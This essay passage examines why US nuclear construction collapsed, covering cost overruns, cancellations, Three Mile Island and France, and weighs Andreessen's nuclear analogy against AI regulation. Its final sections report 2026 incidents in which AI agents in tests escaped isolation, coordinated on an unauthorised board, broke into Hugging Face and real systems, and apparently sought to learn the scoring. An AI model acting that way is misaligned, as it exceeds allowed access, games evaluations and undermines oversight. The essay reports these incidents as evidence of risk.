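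Lack of money cannot explain why the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) cancelled reactors, because the federal utility had no shareholders to protect and could still borrow. It cancelled four in 1982 because it had cut its demand forecasts, and the Energy Information Administration reported that TVA could not justify finishing at least four more.

### Construction

Utilities had poor information about costs from the start. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price, and over the next three years it and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on similar terms. Under these "turnkey" contracts, the manufacturer delivered a finished plant and absorbed any overrun. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars, but other utilities concluded from their prices that reactors were cheap. The rush of orders that followed became known as the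 "great bandwagon market". *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes it as a boom that nobody had anticipated.

The manufacturers then stopped offering fixed prices, and the utilities had to pay for overruns themselves. In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian argue that manufacturers, utilities and government officials kept repeating one another's hopeful estimates instead of checking them against finished plants. The 1986 study, which covers 75 reactors and excludes the turnkey plants, shows how inaccurate the estimates were. It gives overnight costs in 1982 dollars per kilowatt.

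| Construction began | Reactors | Estimate at the start | Actual cost | Actual ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

Eight of the plants in the last two rows were still unfinished, so their "actual" costs are late estimates. The study removed inflation and interest, so neither explains these overruns. Including them makes the increase look far larger. Komanoff, in Multinational Monitor (1986), put the price of a typical new reactor at $3 billion, fifteen to twenty times what one had cost in the early 1970s.

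Utilities raised their cost estimates as work went on, but never by enough. When the plants begun in 1970 and 1971 were 90 per cent complete, the average estimate was still $1,105 per kilowatt, about a fifth below the actual cost.

Construction went badly partly because reactors grew faster than anyone could learn to build them. No reactor ordered before 1962 reached 300 megawatts. The average order was about 660 megawatts in 1965 and more than 1,000 by 1970, when the country had only 20 working reactors, most of them much smaller. Utilities expected larger plants to be cheaper per kilowatt. In the 1986 study's regressions, making a reactor 25 per cent larger cut its cost per kilowatt by 12 per cent if construction time stayed the same. But larger reactors took 18 per cent longer to build, and the longer schedule was associated with a 22 per cent increase in cost, which more than offset the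 saving.

American builders did not repeat a design often enough to get good at it. Each utility chose its own manufacturer, engineering firm and layout. In 1989 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 64 utilities that owned the country's 110 licensed reactors. The 1986 study found that utilities that managed construction themselves built for about 35 per cent less than those that hired an outside manager. It also found that these utilities' costs fell as they gained experience, while outside contractors' costs did not.

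### The reasons utilities gave

A 1983 study by the Energy Information Administration examined all 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982. The agency took the reasons for cancellation from state commissions' decisions where these existed and more than $50 million was at stake, and asked the utilities about the rest. Most cancellations had more than one reason.

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 52 |
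| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Regulatory changes and uncertainty | 38 |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

No utility gave regulation as its only reason for a cancellation, but they cancelled five reactors solely for lack of money. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) had already given a similar list of reasons, headed by the slowdown in demand after 1974, and also included shortages of materials and skilled workers.

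These reasons are partly self-serving. A utility that wanted to recover its losses from customers had to persuade a state commission that it had acted prudently, so it had a strong incentive to blame the economy or the NRC. Bad management is not on the 1983 list. The study also cautions that how often a cause was mentioned is a poor guide to how much it mattered.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel went on producing heat. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed, because a light on the control panel showed that it had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested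 that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted.

The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. In the confusion of the next few days, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people fled (Walker, *Three Mile Island*, 2004). The NRC later put the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 0.01 millisieverts. The linear no-threshold model predicts about one extra cancer death from that exposure.

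The Three Mile Island accident exposed real faults. Safety engineers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but this accident began with a small leak that confused the operators. A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny criticised the operators' training, the control room and the NRC.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. It granted no full-power licences in 1979 and two in 1980. It also required changes to control rooms, instruments and training, and would not license a plant without an approved plan for evacuating the surrounding area. The evacuation rule later caused much trouble at Shoreham. Utilities had to rebuild parts of plants that were nearly finished, when delay is most expensive. Working reactors were also affected, and their average capacity factor fell from 64.5 per cent in 1978 to 56.3 per cent in 1980. It did not pass its 1978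 level until 1990.

The US reactor fleet kept growing after the Three Mile Island accident, from 69 reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, because the NRC later licensed 51 that utilities had already ordered. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) are wrong to argue that the accident halted the fleet's growth. They also repeat the story that the country had a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000. The accident did make plants harder to finish, and 71 of the 124 cancellations up to 2003 came in 1979 or later. It probably also ended any chance that orders would recover in the 1980s.

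### France, and whether reactors must get dearer

France built a large nuclear fleet with the same basic technology, which it licensed from Westinghouse. Its state-owned utility, Électricité de France, bought reactors of standard designs from one manufacturer, first 34 of about 900 megawatts and then 20 of about 1,300. It could borrow with the French state's backing. French reactors produced about 21 times as much electricity in 1990 as in 1973, and by 2002 they supplied 78 per cent of the country's power.

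In *Collapse of an Industry* (1988), the sociologist John L. Campbell argues that the United States, unlike France, had no institution able to plan a national programme, standardise its reactors and pay for them. French demand also fell short of planners' expectations, and by the late 1980s the country had more reactors than it needed. Électricité de France could carry the surplus and export some of the electricity, whereas an American utility in the same position would have cancelled plants.

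Andreessen's supporters can also cite France. Its safety inspectors worked within the industry ministry, which was also promoting nuclear power, and opponents had far fewer chances to hold up a plant in hearings or in court. France differed from the United States in regulation, finance, ownership and reactor design, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

France's record bears on whether nuclear power gets more expensive wherever people build it. Arnulf Grubler, an energy researcher, estimated in 2010 that French costs per kilowatt had more than tripled in real terms between the first reactors and the last, despite the standard designs. Figures from the French state auditor in 2012 showed that they had at most doubled.

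In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs had risen much more slowly in several countries than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* presents these results as a challenge to the usual account, which rested mainly on American and French data. Lovering and Nordhaus worked for the institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power.

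Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight costs leave out interest, which builds up when construction is slow and is a large part of what goes wrong. They also accused the trio of choosing data selectively and of including early experimental reactors that made the long-run trend look better.

The objection about interest matters to anybody deciding whether to buy a reactor. It is weaker as an argument that costs must rise, because a builder that keeps to a short schedule avoids most of the interest. South Korea's record shows that the American increase was not inevitable, but it does not show that lighter regulation would have prevented it, since South Korea also had a state-controlled utility building the same designs repeatedly.

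### Regulation as the cause behind the others

People who blame regulation can accept most of these figures and still argue that regulation was the underlying cause. If new rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, they caused some of the shortage of money and also reduced demand by raising electricity prices.

There is good evidence that regulation raised the cost of plants. The Energy Information Administration said in 1983 that regulation could make a plant slow and expensive enough to justify cancelling it. Its 1986 study found that, with other factors held constant, the real overnight cost rose by about 9 per cent for each year later that construction began. The study attributed this increase to the rules in force when construction began, partly offset by the industry's growing experience. It could not separate the effect of later rule changes from that of bad management.

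The costs of finished plants varied as widely under one regulator as the engineering estimates did. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri shared a standard design that several utilities commissioned together. Their overnight costs were about $1,850 and $2,010 per kilowatt, in 1982 dollars. River Bend in Louisiana, built in the same period, cost about $3,290 per kilowatt, but it had a different type of reactor, so differences in management may not explain the whole gap.

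The argument also fits a plant that ran out of money halfway through construction better than it fits most of the cancelled reactors. Of the 100 in the 1983 study, 18 had reached construction and 70 did not have permission to start. Their owners could see what was happening at other sites and may have cancelled to avoid it, but no rule change had yet forced them to tear anything out.

The argument fails on demand because reactors supplied only about 6 per cent of the country's electricity in 1974. Even doubling their costs would have had little effect on what customers paid. The sudden rise in electricity prices came mainly from oil and other fossil fuels.

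American utilities ordered 259 reactors between 1953 and 1978. Even if they had finished every one and closed none, the country would have had only about a quarter of the 1,000 that Andreessen cites.

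## Whether the nuclear lesson carries over to AI

Andreessen tells the Nixon story in order to make a point about AI. On Huberman Lab, the host, Andrew Huberman, summed up his guest's advice as going "all in" on AI, with whatever constraints people discover they need along the way. Andreessen added: "Not unlike what we should have done with nuclear power." His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear power was worth its risks.
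2. A demand to prove it safe, which no engineer could meet, stopped it.
3. People now make the same demand of AI.
4. Governments should therefore refuse it.

In his manifesto, Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and says it would have stopped nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. He also calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

In the 1970s, the AEC and the NRC regulated reactors by adding constraints as people discovered the need for them, which often made plants already under construction much more expensive. Software is easier to alter than concrete, so the same method may cost AI companies much less. But a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies.

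### Where the precautionary principle came from

Andreessen told Huberman that the German Greens invented the precautionary principle in the 1970s to shut down civilian nuclear power. The principle does date from 1970s West Germany, but the government adopted it for environmental policy in general, before the Greens became a national party in 1980. In *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, Bobbert (2025) finds a version of it in the government's first environmental programme, in 1971. The programme's aim was to prevent environmental damage through precaution (*Vorsorge*) and planning, not merely react to it. The country's main air-pollution law adopted the same aim in 1974.

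Other accounts date the precautionary principle differently, but none credits the Greens. In *How coronavirus has led to the return of the precautionary principle*, Eyres (2020) credits German lawyers and lawmakers, and dates the principle's formal introduction to a 1984 government report. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen traces its roots to German legal ideas of the 1930s about good household management.

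Air pollution that was killing German forests did much to establish the precautionary principle. In 1983 the government required large coal-fired power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke. This early use of the principle imposed high costs on coal, nuclear power's main competitor.

German nuclear law had required precaution since 1959, under an act whose stated purposes included promoting nuclear energy. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court considered whether that law was strict enough for a new breeder reactor at Kalkar. The court held that the law could not demand absolute certainty that no harm would occur, because that would rule out almost every technology. Andreessen's objection is similar, but the court made it while upholding the law.

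Andreessen defines the precautionary principle as a requirement that inventors prove a technology will have no negative effects before they release it. Some official wordings come close, such as a European Parliament summary, quoted by Bobbert, under which a potentially harmful action should wait "until further evidence is provided". The version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio is much weaker. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, likewise describes the principle as acting on incomplete knowledge, not banning things until knowledge is complete.

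A government could follow the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle by requiring AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, without requiring proof that nothing could ever go wrong. American reactor licensing didn't require such proof either, since its legal standard was "adequate protection" of the public.

### Whether anyone demands the same of AI

Even if Andreessen is right that the world needed nuclear power and that an impossible demand for proof stopped it, the lesson applies to AI only if someone is making a similar demand there.

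In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In 2023 the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. Andreessen was exaggerating a real debate when he told Huberman that year that people in Washington wanted AI developers to prove their systems could never be used for bad things.

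Few governments have adopted anything so strict. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to obtain approval. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated its own bill in the US Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would put the burden of proof on the government, the reverse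 of what Andreessen fears.

| Rules | What a company needs before release | Official approval first? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC licensing of reactors, 1970s | A construction permit, then an operating licence | Yes, twice |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment, safeguards and notice to the European Commission | No |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety plan and a report on the model | No |
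| Anthropic's draft US bill | No government licence | No, but a court could block release |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | A security assessment and registration, for many public services | Yes, in practice |

The EU act also has a category for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Companies must show that these systems meet the rules before selling them, though they can usually assess the systems themselves. The closest match to nuclear licensing is in China, where the regulator's main concern is political content.

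Andreessen's defenders can reply that the NRC also began with modest rules and added to them. They could also argue that delay would hurt an AI company more than it hurt a utility. A two-year review is short compared with the 60 years a reactor may run, but a competitor may overtake an AI model within months. The point about delay is a good argument against copying the NRC's procedures, but not against a test that takes two weeks.

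In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen also makes a case against licensing that does not rely on nuclear history. He divides supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "Bootleggers", who expect rules to protect them from competition, and he says the Bootleggers usually win. He may be right that large AI companies would benefit from licences that start-ups could not afford. But nuclear power is a poor example of this, because the utilities that obtained licences often nearly went bankrupt.

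### Aaronson, Alexander and the bet you cannot repeat

Some people who take AI risk more seriously than Andreessen does also make the nuclear comparison. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, used it in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. He recalled that anti-nuclear activists in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world from meltdowns and radioactive waste. He argued that by driving up the cost of nuclear power, they made the world burn more fossil fuel and helped cause climate change.

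Aaronson was warning against certainty, so he would not endorse anyone's detailed scenario for AI, whether utopian or catastrophic. This puts him at odds with the confidence of both Andreessen and the activists. He noted that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He would wait for some concrete harm before restricting it. He also said he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe of up to 2 per cent in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions.

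The essayist Scott Alexander replied the next month in "Kelly Bets on Civilization" (2023). He agreed that excessive caution about nuclear power had done great harm, and that new technology is usually an excellent bet. But he argued that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything on one bet, which a sensible gambler never does, however good the odds.

The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of your money to stake when you can bet repeatedly. If you win with probability *p* and each dollar staked brings *b* dollars of profit, the formula tells you to stake the fraction

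*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*) ÷ *b*

Take a fair coin that pays $2 of profit for each $1 staked. Every dollar you bet returns $1.50 on average, and the formula says to stake a quarter of your money each time. Starting with $1,000 and betting ten times, you would get:

| Stake each time | Average result | Result with five heads and five tails | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | about $57,700 | $0 | 1,023 in 1,024 |
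| A quarter | about $3,250 | about $1,800 | none |

Betting everything has by far the higher average payoff, but that average comes entirely from the 1-in-1,024 chance of ten heads in a row, which would pay about $59 million. In every other case you go broke and have nothing left to stake on the next bet, however good it is.

On this view, a society that builds reactors risks only a small part of what it has. Chernobyl was a terrible loss, but people could still learn from it and build better reactors. A society that refuses to build reactors can usually change its mind too. Andreessen's own manifesto says of the missing plants that "we can now, anytime we decide we want to". There are also substitutes, such as solar power. The economist John Quiggin, criticising the manifesto, points out that the world was adding around 400 GW of solar panels a year, almost as much as all existing nuclear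 capacity (Quiggin 2023). Panels produce far less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than reactors do, so a year's additions would generate perhaps a fifth as much as the world's reactors. Neither solar panels nor new reactors will undo the deaths from coal smoke in the meantime. Still, people can partly recover from having built too few reactors, but they could not recover from extinction.

The Kelly formula alone does not settle the matter, because it maximises the long-run growth of your money, and somebody who valued every extra dollar equally would rightly bet everything each time. Several of Alexander's readers also objected that AI research is many bets, not one. A chess program was a small bet, and a chatbot was a larger one. If each goes well, Kelly's logic implies betting more. That seems right about the systems built so far, but it supports proceeding in stages and checking the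 results rather than betting everything at once.

Andreessen's point about preventable deaths belongs in the calculation as well. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 6 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The delay would then save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

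6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

This leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay. But if the total risk is one in a million, as some sceptics believe, even a delay that removed all of it would save only 8,000 lives on average. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether waiting would make it less likely, and the history of nuclear power is little help in answering either question.

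### One dial for every technology

Alexander wants many more reactors and also strict rules for the most powerful AI. In "The Dial of Progress" (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, tried to explain why Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen do not hold both positions. His theory is that they think public debate cannot handle exceptions, and that they see a single dial that sets how much society restricts everything, from housing to energy to AI. On this theory, they oppose all talk of AI risk because it turns the dial toward more restriction, and they care less about whether a particular argument is sound than about its effect on the dial.

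This is speculation about other people's motives, but the manifesto gives it some support. Andreessen lists "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management", the precautionary principle and "de-growth" as names for one long campaign against technology, which treats people who worry about extinction and people who want a smaller economy as the same enemy.

Mowshowitz thinks the single dial partly exists, and would turn it up as far as it goes, despite fearing that AI could kill everyone. In a society that built more houses and power stations, people might feel less need to gamble on AI. He proposed a trade in which people worried about AI would campaign harder for progress elsewhere, and their opponents would stop using bad arguments to dismiss the risk.

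The post *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses nuclear power to show that regulation can hold back one industry while the rest of society keeps advancing, and suggests that AI could go the same way. In the decades when American utilities ordered no reactors, American companies built the personal computer industry and the commercial internet, where Andreessen made his fortune. That history makes nuclear power a strange example for anyone who believes all technology advances or stalls together.

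### Control, defence and China

Andreessen has three main replies to people who think AI is more dangerous than a reactor. One is that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He told Huberman, "When we want the machines turned on, they're turned on," and said the same about turning them off.

A reactor has no goals either. People owned and controlled Three Mile Island, and half the core melted because they misunderstood what the reactor was doing. AI developers had comparable trouble in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised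 message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. The agents did not need to be alive to do this, and an off switch is useful only if someone knows when to press it.

Andreessen's second reply is that AI can supply the defences. He accepts that it could help people design pathogens or break into computers, and wants governments to use it to develop vaccines and security tools. Fortune (2023) reports a similar proposal to counter fake content with systems that let people verify what is real. Using AI for defence is a good idea whatever the rules are, but defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to design a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Testing a model before release would give defenders more time to prepare.

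The third reply is Andreessen's view, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". AI differs from nuclear power here in a way that helps his case. Cancelling an American reactor gave France no power over the United States, but if AI proves decisive in war, falling behind could be as hard to recover from as the losses Alexander fears. This would be a reason to hurry even if the NRC had never existed, though, so the nuclear story doesn't strengthen it. Nor does it support the idea that a country must choose between requiring approval and moving quickly, since China has required companies to register public chatbots and has kept producing strong models.

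### The opposite lesson

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws a different conclusion from nuclear history. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that when a technology's makers fail to control its risks, people lose its benefits too, and that this happened with nuclear power because of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Andreessen partly agrees. When Huberman asked him why countries were closing reactors, he mentioned all three accidents, along with the atomic bomb and films about nuclear-powered supervillains.

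Russell's version of the nuclear lesson fits Europe better than the United States. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided within months of Fukushima to close its reactors. But American orders for new reactors had collapsed well before Three Mile Island.

There is good evidence that safety work could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling, but noticed in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other operators, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. Even if the industry had too many expensive rules, it still failed to give operators clearer instructions, which would have cost almost nothing compared with the rebuilding that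 the NRC ordered afterwards.

So far, the AI incidents of 2026 have not had the effect that Three Mile Island did. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's own models broke into real systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. But nobody had to flee their home, and no federal agency stopped companies from releasing new models. The NRC could withhold operating licences after Three Mile Island, whereas American AI companies do not need a licence.
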